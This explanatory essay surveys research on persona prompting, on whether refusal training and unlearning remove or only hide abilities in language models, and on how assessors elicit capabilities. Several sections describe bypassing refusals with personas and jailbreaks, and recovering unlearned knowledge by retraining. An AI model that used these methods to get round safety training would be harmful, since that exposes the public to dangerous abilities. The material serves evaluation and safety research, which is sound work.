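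### 162 roles and no reliable winner

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) made the missing comparison on a large scale in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They gave chat models from four families 2,410 MMLU questions, both without a role and with each of 162 roles. The roles included 112 occupations, and most of the rest were relationships such as friend or mother.

No role improved accuracy by a statistically significant margin compared with using no role, even though luck should somewhat inflate the highest of 162 scores. Most roles made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy. None of the roles had a measurable effect on two Qwen2.5 models, while the largest Llama model did worse with a number of them.

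Roles that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than roles that didn't. Prompts of the form "You are talking to a lawyer" also did slightly better than prompts of the form "You are a lawyer", which suggests that the benefit may not come from playing the expert.

This null result rules out large average gains more firmly than small ones. Suppose a role changes whether a model is right on 10% of the 2,410 questions, half for the better and half for the worse. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then √(0.10/2,410), or about 0.64 percentage points. A test of one model with one wording would usually detect a two-point gain but could easily miss a half-point gain.

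Zheng and colleagues found a significant improvement when they picked the best role for each question separately. But picking it requires knowing the right answer, so this is a form of coverage, and some of the improvement may be luck. They also tried several ways of predicting the best role without the answer, and these often did no better than choosing at random.

### Experts, names and favourite colours

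Luz de Araujo and colleagues defined what a persona should do before measuring what it does. They tested nine open chat models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 21,575 questions from 27 tasks in factual knowledge, mathematics and logic. The models always output the most likely token, so sampling added no randomness.

The first measure, expertise advantage, is the expert's score minus the score without a persona, and it should never be negative. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the persona helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. The best case was Llama-3.1-70B, which improved significantly on 37% of tasks when its persona was an expert in the question's specific area. Gemma-2-27B got significantly worse on 22% of tasks with very specialised experts, twice as many as it improved on.

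The expert personas that helped most may have contained hints about how to solve the task. Simple labels such as "You are an expert in biology" had no significant effect on average. The significant gains came from personas that another model, Gemma-2-27B, wrote after reading each question. Gemma was given example personas to follow, including an expert in modular arithmetic for a problem about remainders. Another example, for a question that came with a passage contradicting well-known facts, was an expert in using such passages "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge". This persona is close to an instruction for solving the task, so part of the gain may come from Gemma's analysis of the question.

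Another measure, fidelity, tests whether personas with more relevant education or expertise score higher. It is a rank correlation, the number of pairs of personas in the expected order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Six levels of education make 15 pairs, so if only two neighbouring levels are swapped, fidelity is (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87.

The largest Llama and Gemma models' scores often rose roughly in order of the character's education level, but the differences were small. On average, each extra level added 0.7 percentage points, so the five steps from "uneducated" to "graduate level" would add about 3.5. Real people with such different schooling would differ far more on these tests. Li and colleagues similarly found that telling a model to be a weak or a strong student barely changes its score.

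The remaining measure, robustness, is the largest drop in performance caused by details that should make no difference. The researchers told the models "Your name is" followed by one of twelve names, or "Your favorite color is" followed by one of six colours. These details significantly affected between 14% and 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of detail, and the worst drops were almost 30 points.

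Picking the best or worst of several scores exaggerates the gain or loss. If twelve names had no effect and their scores varied independently, the lowest would be about 1.6 standard errors below the average. On the smallest task, with 200 questions, that is at most about six points, so chance can't explain a drop of almost 30. The average loss was also significant in a regression that included all the names and colours.

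Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. The researchers tried telling the models to ignore irrelevant attributes. They also tried having the models answer without a persona and then revise the answer in character. Both methods made the models with at least 70 billion parameters more robust, but generally failed with the smaller ones.

### Losses tied to gender and other social categories

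A person's favourite colour doesn't indicate their ability, but many people hold stereotypes about gender, ethnicity and disability, and training data contains those stereotypes. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta and colleagues (2024) reported that models given personas showed implicit biases in their reasoning. When such a bias makes a model perform worse, the loss differs from a simulated child's mistakes because the prompt hasn't asked the model to be less able.

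Salewski and colleagues found a similar bias in descriptions. They had models describe types of car and bird while playing a man or a woman, or a black or a white person, and gave the descriptions to a program that had to recognise the cars and birds in photographs. The program recognised cars better when the persona was a man rather than a woman, or black rather than white. For birds, both differences were reversed. The same network wrote all the descriptions, so it could evidently write the better ones, and the weaker ones reflect what the persona led it to write.

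In tests with an answer key, a role's gender can have very little effect. Zheng and colleagues compared matching roles such as father and mother. Gender-neutral roles did significantly better than gendered ones, and masculine roles did slightly better than feminine ones. The differences were small, though, and only two of the sixteen roles were neutral. For occupations, the share of men in the real workforce didn't predict accuracy.

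Any change to a prompt can alter a model's answers, so these differences might have little to do with the personas themselves. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) controlled for this by comparing 162 personas, covering categories such as gender, sexual orientation and occupation, with 30 rewordings of "a helpful assistant" in seven models. Results varied more among the personas than among the rewordings in every model and on all five sets of questions. A persona's content therefore has an effect beyond that of changing a few words. But greater variation doesn't show which groups fare worse, or whether the changes follow stereotypes.

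A persona that a tester adds for realism can lower the model's score without anyone noticing. A simulated customer called Gustavo who likes green, for example, might do much worse on a reasoning task than the default assistant, and the tester would have no reason to expect this from the description.

### Better style, lower accuracy

Expert personas look more useful on tests without an answer key. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) compared tests with and without answer keys on six fairly small open models. It used three lengths of each persona, from a label of about five tokens, such as "You are a mathematician", to a description of about 150 tokens.

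On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the five-token label and 66.3% with the long description. The researchers took whichever of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability as its answer. They didn't let the model reason first, so an expert character that would normally do better by working through the problem couldn't do so.

For social science questions, the "expert" was actually a description of a helpful assistant. With it, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Nothing in the description implies ignorance of social science, so it more likely disrupted how the model chose a letter, which would be a failure of the test format rather than a loss of knowledge.

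For written answers, Hu and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part requests in eight categories, and had another language model score each reply from 1 to 10. Long expert personas raised scores in five categories, including writing, extracting information (by 0.65 points) and science (by 0.60). Scores fell in coding (by 0.65), the humanities (by 0.20) and mathematics (by 0.10). In one example, a model without a persona correctly calculated the chance of rolling a total of at least three with two dice as 35/36. When given a mathematician persona, it miscounted the outcomes and answered incorrectly.

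Each category has only ten requests, so many of these changes could be due to chance. In reasoning, for instance, the average rose from 7.30 to 7.70, but the paper gives margins of nearly half a point on each figure. The fall on MMLU is much better established because it was measured on more than 14,000 questions.

A persona can also change how often a model refuses. JailbreakBench is a set of prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A long description of a "safety monitor" raised the refusal rate on these prompts from 53.2% to 70.9%, while the short label raised it by 8.9 points. A model that refuses more often shows less ability on harmful tasks, but the network may still have that ability.

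Because personas helped with some requests and hurt with others, Hu and colleagues trained an add-on that reproduces persona-style answers, along with a switch that turns it on only when it is likely to help. In Qwen2.5-7B, the switch activated the add-on for about 6% of MMLU questions and over 70% of the safety prompts. MMLU accuracy did not change, and the average over all the tests rose from 71.8 to 73.5. Because the add-on changes the weights, these are the scores of a new network.

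Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, found that the gains and losses from assigning a model an expert role can cancel out even within a single answer. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions in six fields, and another model scored the answers out of five on six qualities. The best of three methods for assigning a role used a program to choose a suitable one from a list of 38 for each question. This raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy fell from 4.05 to 4.01, and the overall average hardly changed.

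The expert roles did best on requests for advice, especially in medicine and psychology, where caution and structure are useful, and worst on requests to explain a concept. For example, an economist character asked how higher interest rates bring down inflation may just give a longer answer with more jargon.

### The models of 2026

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, tested newer models on requests from real conversations in which a user had assigned a role, such as "as a data scientist". They made two versions of each request, one with the role and one without. Both versions included the same rules that a program could check, such as a word limit or a required closing phrase. A language model scored the other qualities against checklists.

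The table shows how adding the role changed the results for five of the eight models, in percentage points.

| Model | Depth of expertise | Rules followed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | −29.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.0 | −30.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | −28.9 |

The gains in depth remained after the researchers adjusted for length, so longer answers probably don't fully explain them. Human raters also largely agreed with the model's scores for depth. In one case, the user wanted a way to detect sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction program. In the role of a data scientist, it explained how to deal with the small number of sepsis cases in the data and warned that the usual fluids can be dangerous for patients with brain injuries. The network could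 already produce this more useful answer, even though the default character hadn't.

It is unclear whether the experts were also more accurate. The main judge, Qwen3.5-397B, rated most models' answers as more correct with a role, but the effect reversed when models from other companies judged a sample of the answers. The experts also gave more statistics and named more institutions without support, apparently because they wrote more.

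The failures to follow rules are much firmer evidence, because they don't depend on a judge's opinion and length doesn't explain them. They are also failures of the character, since GPT-5.4 followed the rules considerably more often without the role. Anyone who tested its cardiologist or data scientist would therefore have underestimated how well the network can follow instructions.

Two of the six models Hu and colleagues tested had learned to reason at length by training on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. Both did better on the reasoning, coding and science requests in MT-Bench when given any persona, so a writer persona helped about as much as a programmer persona. Over all eight categories, one model gained about 0.2 points and the other lost 0.05, and experts that matched the request did no better than the average persona. The researchers think the extra text prompts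 longer or better reasoning. If so, the gain came from the added context and not from the expertise. These models were small, and the strongest reasoning models may not respond the same way.

### Why the gains are small

Telling a chat model to be an expert may change little because developers already use post-training to make the assistant answer as accurately as it can. Lu and colleagues found that the network represents the default assistant similarly to roles such as consultant and reviewer. This would explain why the janus anecdote describes a large improvement in an early model, while Zheng and colleagues found none in chat models.

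The obvious test is to give the same expert prompts to a base model and to the chat model made from it. If the explanation is right, the base model should improve much more. But the large studies of expert personas used only models that had already learned to follow instructions, so the only evidence on this comparison so far is an anecdote.

Post-training may have moved the assistant closer to the network's best performance without reaching it. Zheng and colleagues mention that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt has improved accuracy on a wide range of questions. The characters in those tests had room to improve, and telling them how to work brought out more of the network's ability than giving them a job title usually does.

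Persona text might also distract the model. Names and colours support this idea, since they can't help with the task but still lower the score. On MMLU, longer personas did more harm than short ones, and Hu and colleagues suggest that the extra instructions interfere with the recall of facts. Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.7% on MMLU without a persona, 69.0% with matching experts, and 66.9% on average across all twelve personas. This pattern would make sense if any persona lowered the score and a suitable one made up for part of the loss. A proper test would compare expert descriptions with neutral text of the same length.

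Graders' preferences help explain why results differ so much between kinds of test. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, an email to a supervisor scored 7 when written without a persona and 9 when written with one. The second email had a subject line and a numbered list of questions. Such features may well improve an email, but they can't correct a wrong multiple-choice answer. Xiao and colleagues also warn that models acting as judges may favour long answers and professional vocabulary.

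I think another reason is that "You are an expert" contains so little information. A physics question already shows that the answer requires physics, and the label adds no fact or method. In *Principled Personas*, the personas that raised accuracy most consistently named the particular topic or technique, which helps at least a little with the problem.

### What a tie between the expert and the assistant shows

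If a physicist character and the default assistant both average 80%, each score shows that the network's ability is at least 80%, and the physicist's score adds no further information. The network's ability might be exactly 80%, in which case no prompt could do better, or it might be 95%, with both characters scoring 15 points below it.

To distinguish these cases, a tester has to change more than the job title, for example by adding worked examples, a suggested method or instructions to check the answer. If one of these changes raises the score to 90% on new questions, both characters were underperforming. If none does, a limit near 80% becomes more plausible, especially if the tester has tried many different kinds of prompt. A tie across 162 roles is weaker evidence of a limit than it sounds, because the prompts differ only in a word or two.

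An expert persona and the default assistant can also get the same average score while answering different questions correctly. Out of 100 answers, the persona might correct eight of the assistant's and spoil eight others. The corrections might show knowledge that the assistant failed to use, or they might be arbitrary changes of the kind that any rewording produces. A tester could reword both prompts many times and check whether the expert keeps doing better on the same questions. If it does, the expert is better at those questions, and the two characters together show more of the network's ability than either does alone.

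An expert persona outscoring the default assistant is more informative than a tie. If the physicist averages 86% on questions that weren't used to choose the persona, and the assistant averages 80%, the assistant's score understates the network's ability by about six points or more. Llama-3.1-70B did significantly better on more than a third of its tasks with a suitable expert persona, so a tester who used only the default character would have underestimated the model on those tasks.

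An expert character's failure shows much less about the model's abilities than its success does. In Dynomight's chess experiments, people could easily have mistaken GPT-4o's poor play as a grandmaster for the limit of the network's ability if nobody had tried more elaborate prompts.

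## Does refusal training remove an ability or hide it?

Developers use post-training to teach the assistant character to decline any request that might help someone do serious harm. The character then displays almost no ability on those tasks, whatever the network could do, because it doesn't attempt them, whereas a grandmaster character that blunders has tried to find a good move. The training may have removed the ability from the weights, or it may have masked the ability, leaving it in the weights but keeping it out of the output.

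A second character can sometimes show whether refusal training removed an ability or hid it. If the assistant declines a question and another character produced by the same weights answers it correctly, the training only hid the ability. Persona prompts have sometimes drawn out such answers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a large body of work in which various prompts brought out abilities that developers had trained models not to show. Lu and colleagues found that deliberate prompting can move a model away from its default assistant character. Prompts can also make models refuse more often, as Hu and colleagues' "safety monitor" persona did.

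### Willing answers and correct ones

A character's answer shows that refusal training hid an ability only if the answer is correct, because a character who is supposed to have dangerous knowledge may answer willingly without displaying any.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) give a harmless example of willingness without ability. They trained networks on web text from which they had removed most of the medical content, then turned the largest ones into chat models. These models readily answered health questions, but their answers were mostly nonsense. One wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Giving such a network a doctor persona would presumably have made its tone more professional but added very little medical knowledge.

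The same networks show that a model can learn to refuse questions without being able to answer them, so a refusal is no evidence of the ability to answer. When Rathi and Radford trained these networks to decline health questions, one of the filtered networks declined them about twice as often as a network trained on unfiltered text, and it still answered ordinary requests. The researchers suggest that it only had to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones.

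Looking inside the network doesn't easily separate the two cases either. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four closely matched questions. In each set, one question had no available answer (because it concerned an invented person, for instance), one asked for something a model should withhold, and two were similar questions that a model should answer. In six models, the researchers measured how the activations shifted between the answerable questions and each kind of refusal. At the layer where the two shifts were most alike, their similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, where 1 means the same direction. Signs of whether the model lacked the knowledge or was withholding it appeared mainly in the upper layers.

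A correct answer from a second character may also understate the network's ability. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that answers obtained by bypassing a refusal are often less accurate, although *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports a smaller loss in more capable models.

Each success shows only that the ability to do that task was hidden. A network that correctly answers one chemistry question it had declined may be unable to answer another. Even if every character fails, the ability may still be in the weights, because some abilities may return only with further training. Stronger evidence has to come from the weights.

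### What fine-tuning changes inside a network

Refusal training is a form of fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained network on a smaller set of examples. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) examines what fine-tuning does to existing abilities in networks small enough to analyze in detail.

In one experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a network to count how often a letter such as "a" occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count "b"s, using strings that always contained exactly one more "b" than "a", so the network could get every answer right by counting the "a"s and adding one. Its accuracy at counting "a"s fell sharply, as though it had lost the ability. But when the fine-tuning had used small adjustments to the weights, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to start restoring the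 ability. Jain and colleagues use the word "wrapper" for a thin addition like this, which leaves the old ability in place. Larger adjustments sometimes changed the network more deeply, so fine-tuning doesn't always leave an ability intact.

The researchers also tested small language models that wrote children's stories. The models had learned to include a plot twist on request, and the researchers fine-tuned them in several ways to stop. One fine-tuned model wrote a twist in 12% of its stories, the same share as a control model that had never seen a story with a twist. The researchers then trained both to write twists. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model included one in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 75% and 81%.

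The control makes this a good test, because any model will learn to write twists with enough training. The fine-tuned model learned faster than the control, which had no hidden ability to recover, and that suggests masking. The percentages are rough, though. Nearly all are multiples of a sixteenth, so each may come from only 16 stories, and 56% against 31% would then be nine stories against five. Measurements of how well the models predicted such stories also suggest masking. The fine-tuned models improved within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

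Later studies looked for the same pattern in larger models. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) located where models store facts by comparing pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied activations from the model's run on the true statement into its run on the false one, one layer and one token at a time, and recorded where this moved the model's verdict towards "true". For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps for the base and chat models were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. But the direction in the activations associated with refusal differed between the two models.

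This fits the idea that post-training adds refusal and leaves stored facts where they were. But Du and colleagues tested facts about cities, numbers and Spanish words, which no model refuses to discuss. To draw a firm conclusion about refusal, someone would have to repeat the experiment with facts that the chat model declines to state.

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models to refuse harmful requests in three different ways and found that the method changed how the network computed a refusal. They wanted a refusal that doesn't depend on a few fragile components, doesn't reduce the model's general ability, and can be corrected through small edits. None of the methods achieved all three goals.

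### Do deleted facts come back?

Refusal training may leave knowledge in place, so researchers have tried to delete it with methods called unlearning. One method reverses ordinary training, making the network worse at predicting text about the unwanted subject while keeping its performance on other text. Another, called RMU, pushes the network's activations towards a random direction whenever the subject comes up. After either method, the network usually does badly on questions about the subject, no matter which character it plays.

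Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a way to check whether a model has lost the facts it was trained to forget. The tester takes a model trained to forget the years of 785 historical events, retrains it on 628 of them, and then asks about the other 157. Learning that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 doesn't help anyone guess the year of an unrelated battle. So if the model gets the other years right again, they must still have been in its weights, and the retraining only undid whatever was hiding them.

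Deeb and Roger ran this test mainly on Llama 3 8B, using historical dates, exam questions and specialist questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. They tried three unlearning methods, at strengths where the network lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material. After retraining, the network's accuracy on the questions left out of the retraining was at least 88% of what the original network scored after the same retraining. Even when they applied RMU, one of the three methods, so heavily that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, the level of guessing, retraining still brought back most of the dates.

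The 88% figure somewhat overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original network scored 70% on four-option questions, 88% of that would be about 62%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing leaves 37 points, compared with 45 for the original network, so roughly four fifths of the original knowledge would have been recovered. A network that had lost all of it would still score about 25% by guessing, which would count as a recovery of about 36%.

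Deeb and Roger got a different result for facts that a network learned late. They fine-tuned a network on the birthdays of invented people and then made it unlearn the birthdays. For two of the three unlearning methods, recovery was below 35%, which may be little better than guessing. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which makes those facts easier to erase. If so, researchers who teach a network something new and then delete it will overestimate how well their method works on older knowledge.

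To check that their test can find hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a network in which the facts were certainly present. They trained only the first half of its layers to teach it birthdays, then only the second half to suppress some of them. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining the network on some of them raised its accuracy on the others to 83%. The test could still miss facts if each were hidden in a different part of a network, because retraining on some would then not recover the others.

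Retraining could also overstate how much knowledge a model had kept. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) fine-tuned models on questions about one set of people and found that accuracy rose significantly on questions about different people. The models may have become better at that style of question, so some of what looks like recovered knowledge may be test-taking skill. Deeb and Roger could check for this with the birthdays, because a network that had never learned them reached only 31% after retraining. The same check for historical dates would need a network that had never read about them.

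Newer methods do better, though none has clearly solved the problem. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's four-fifths design as its standard test. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) compares its new method with an earlier one designed to withstand retraining. After retraining, the new method left 61% less word-for-word recall of the deleted text than the earlier one, but only 19% less knowledge of what the text said. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that existing methods tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the network's general abilities.

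Part of the reason may be that these methods act mostly near the output. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a network's activations before and after unlearning and found them nearly the same through the first two thirds of the layers, diverging sharply only near the output. A change confined to the last layers could hide knowledge while leaving it intact. Retraining Maia-2's output layer was similarly enough to get good moves from the model while it was imitating a beginner.

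### Identical behaviour from different weights

One way to try to remove an ability is to train a network until it behaves exactly like one that never had it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tried this under ideal conditions in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small network on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual network to match the English-only network's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically.

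The researchers then taught Korean to both networks. The one that had once known Korean learned it much faster than the English-only network. A third network, which had started from random weights and learned to imitate the English-only network in the same way, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only network did. The same thing happened when the researchers tried to hide multiplication and division instead of Korean.

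Two networks can give nearly the same answers even though only one of them has the ability in its weights. Tests of their ordinary behaviour can't distinguish them, and the difference appears only when someone changes the weights. If ability is measured by the best score any prompt can reach, the two networks may even have equal ability.

The third network also suggests a remedy. Developers can suppress an ability by ordinary unlearning, then train a fresh network to imitate the resulting network. The fresh network copies the behaviour but never had the ability, so it has none to uncover. In Lee and colleagues' tests, networks made this way resisted relearning far better than networks that had only gone through unlearning, and sometimes almost as well as networks that had never seen the unwanted material.

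Training a fresh network takes a lot of computing, so the researchers also tried partly scrambling the old one's weights and repairing the damage by imitation. At its strongest setting, this method gave the same resistance as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computing. These results come from small networks and artificial tasks.

### Never learning it in the first place

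The most direct way to keep an ability out of the weights is to leave the relevant text out of pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues did this with specialist biology, as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter networks on 550 billion tokens each. In the simplest version, a program discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the main collection. In a gentler version, a second program checked the flagged documents from the final stage of training and kept the harmless ones.

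Multiple-choice questions were a poor measure of what these networks had learned, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard four-option test. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format, in which the network rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered networks scored at about chance in that format. Their general abilities showed no loss.

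O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered networks the missing material. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, the networks still performed worse than the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards, all added after pretraining, had typically failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

A second comparison better distinguishes masking from removal. The researchers fine-tuned the networks on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the subject. An unfiltered network protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles activations much as RMU does, quickly regained its knowledge, while the filtered networks didn't improve. The unfiltered network could hardly have learned the missing biology from those articles, so the knowledge must have been in its weights all along.

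Rathi and Radford removed only individual medical words and phrases from the training text, keeping the rest of each document. Their largest network, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a network trained on unfiltered text with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered networks scored near chance on two medical exams. Undoing the word-level filtering took 13 times as much medical text as undoing RMU.

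In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and also, during pretraining, repeatedly trained the network to predict some of those documents badly. The table shows how much medical text each network then needed before it predicted such text as well as a network of the same size trained on unfiltered data.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
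| Documents filtered | 0.13 million tokens | 0.10 million tokens |
| Words and phrases filtered | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Documents filtered, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Documents filtered, with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

In the larger network, suppression multiplied the amount of retraining needed by about 20. But retraining eventually reversed the effects of every method, and even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of that network's pretraining data.

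These figures are far below O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million tokens, probably because the two teams measured different things. A network can learn to predict medical prose well from its vocabulary and style, long before it can answer specialist questions. The networks also differed in size and subject.

Glarou and Jaggi's results also make relearning speed harder to use as a test. The network with filtered documents had seen little medical text, yet it caught up after 100,000 tokens, so fast relearning doesn't prove that an ability was hidden. The suppressed network took 20 times as long as one that had never seen the documents. This suggests that its training had made medicine harder to learn, so slow relearning doesn't prove that an ability was removed either. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether the suppressed network contained less medical knowledge or only organised it differently.

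### What would count as removal

For a single fact, Deeb and Roger give an exact definition. Let Y be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, let θ be the trained weights, and let U(θ) be the weights after unlearning. The unlearning has removed the fact if and only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If history had gone differently and the answer were 1949, the final weights would be no different, apart from the randomness of training. Someone with unlimited skill at reading weights could then do no better than guess.

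Nobody can rerun history to check this, and the definition only works for facts that are practically impossible to guess. A skill such as programming doesn't divide into independent facts, so Deeb and Roger's test doesn't apply to it. For a skill, it is more practical to compare the network with one of the same design that never had the skill. If the network needs as many examples to learn the skill as the comparison network does, under several kinds of retraining, that is good evidence of removal. Faster learning suggests that some of the skill remained. Much slower learning means that the earlier training added an obstacle, in which case the comparison can't show whether any of the skill remains.

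By this standard, little of the evidence suggests that refusal training removes an ability. It usually seems to hide the ability instead, although most of the direct tests were of unlearning or other fine-tuning, and nobody has run the full comparison on a leading chat model. Filtering the training data comes much closer to removing an ability, provided the filter catches nearly all of the relevant text.

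Whether refusal training removes an ability or hides it matters less when a company keeps the weights private. Users can supply only prompts and documents, and the company can screen both requests and replies. An ability that no prompt can reach is of little use to users, even if it is still in the weights. But the company can't be sure that no prompt will reach it, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that a network that resists retraining gives better grounds for confidence.

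Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the network, and nobody can recall the copies. People with modest skills and a little computing can then recover a masked ability, in some cases without any text on the subject. If the network never had the ability, they have to teach it. Computing is rarely the obstacle, since someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can usually run thousands, but good material may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that the data and questions for their stand-in subject, along with similar sets for other fields, cost more than $200,000 to produce.

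A filtered network can also still use information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered networks a passage containing the answer, the networks did well on questions about the biology that had been filtered out. Adding circuit breaking made the networks much worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a network and gave it the passage.

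## What an assessor of capabilities may conclude

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was still testing. "Critical" is a threshold in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities. When it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) reported that this was its first model to reach that threshold.

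In August OpenAI lacked the evidence to say that Astra couldn't do something, which is different from saying that it could. By the release, OpenAI was ready to say that it could. People who assess models for developers, governments or independent groups constantly have to choose between such statements, and showing that a model can do something takes much less evidence than showing that it can't.

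### One clean success

To show that a network can do a task, an assessor needs one clean success by any character the network plays, whether a professor, a ten-year-old or a dog. The success is clean if someone has checked the answer, and if luck, memorised answers, hints in the prompt and human help can't explain it.

METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, recommends keeping solutions to test tasks out of the training data. It also asks assessors to collect specific evidence of memorisation before excluding a high-scoring task. Such evidence includes a long word-for-word quotation from a known solution, or a finished program written in one go on a task that normally takes several rounds of debugging.

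Developers could also tune a model to a test they have seen. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced a method that keeps an outside group's questions inside a cryptographic "box" while a model answers them, so that nobody can use them to prepare later models. The company tried the method on a small Gemini model with partners that included the Singapore AI Safety Institute.

A single success doesn't show that a network is reliable. If a character succeeds once in 20 attempts, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is above about 0.26%. But even that rate is enough for some dangerous tasks, because someone who could make 1,000 attempts and see which ones worked would have a 92% chance of at least one success.

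### Fifty failures

Suppose a character fails all 50 of its attempts at a task. If its success rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%. So the assessor can rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 5.8%, and only for the prompt that produced this character.

A model may perform far better with a different prompt or set-up. A new set-up raised GPT-4 Turbo's score at exploiting software flaws by 66 percentage points, and extra attempts raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's score on software repairs by about 40 points. The search for prompts, tools or training that bring out a model's best performance is called elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, estimates that elicitation can improve performance as much as training with five to twenty times the computing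 power. For a developer that tripled its training compute every year, that would equal between one and a half and almost three years of growth.

Techniques for improving a model's performance include giving it a command line, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having copies of the model criticise one another. Much of the gain may therefore come from using more computation. UK AISI also notes that malicious users differ in skill, expertise and access to computing, so an assessor who concludes that a model cannot do something should specify which users the conclusion covers.

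### Which failures to believe

METR's guidelines address this problem by sorting failures by how easily someone could fix them. The assessor first gives the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, along with a scaffold, a program that lets it take many steps in a row. The assessor then runs the model on a set of development tasks, reads the transcripts, fixes the main causes of failure and repeats. The model attempts a separate set of test tasks only after these fixes.

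METR calls a failure spurious if a simple fix would work on almost any set of tasks. Examples are a refusal, a bug that cuts off the instructions, or an unchecked answer from a model with plenty of tokens left. The assessor can fix the problem and run the task again, or count the task as a success. Failures with no obvious fix, such as muddled reasoning about a difficult concept, still count as failures. Other failures involve a trade-off, where the fix would help on this task but could hurt on others. For example, a model might run out of tokens because it checks every step. METR lets the assessor treat such a failure as spurious or as real, but an assessor who treats it as real must first have tried to fix the problem on the development tasks.

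Suppose a model solves 10 of 40 test tasks, refuses 6, loses 4 to a bug, fails 5 through trade-offs and fails 15 for no fixable reason. Its score is 25%, or 50% if the assessor counts the spurious failures (the refusals and the bug) as successes, or 62.5% if the trade-offs count too. Apart from sampling error, the 25% is a lower bound on what the network can do, so an assessor should use it to claim that the network has an ability. The 62.5% is a guess at what more work might bring out, which makes it a better starting point for claims about what the network cannot do.

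METR acknowledges that the guess can be wrong in both directions. The model might have failed some of the refused tasks anyway, or a failure that looks real might disappear with a better tool. When it published the guidelines, METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether the categories work as it expected.

As a check on assessors, METR also suggests that they declare they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team should then try to find one. Assessors can also run their whole procedure on a model in which someone has hidden an ability. If they don't find it, their failure to find a hidden ability in a new model is only weak evidence that it has none.

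### What can support "it cannot"

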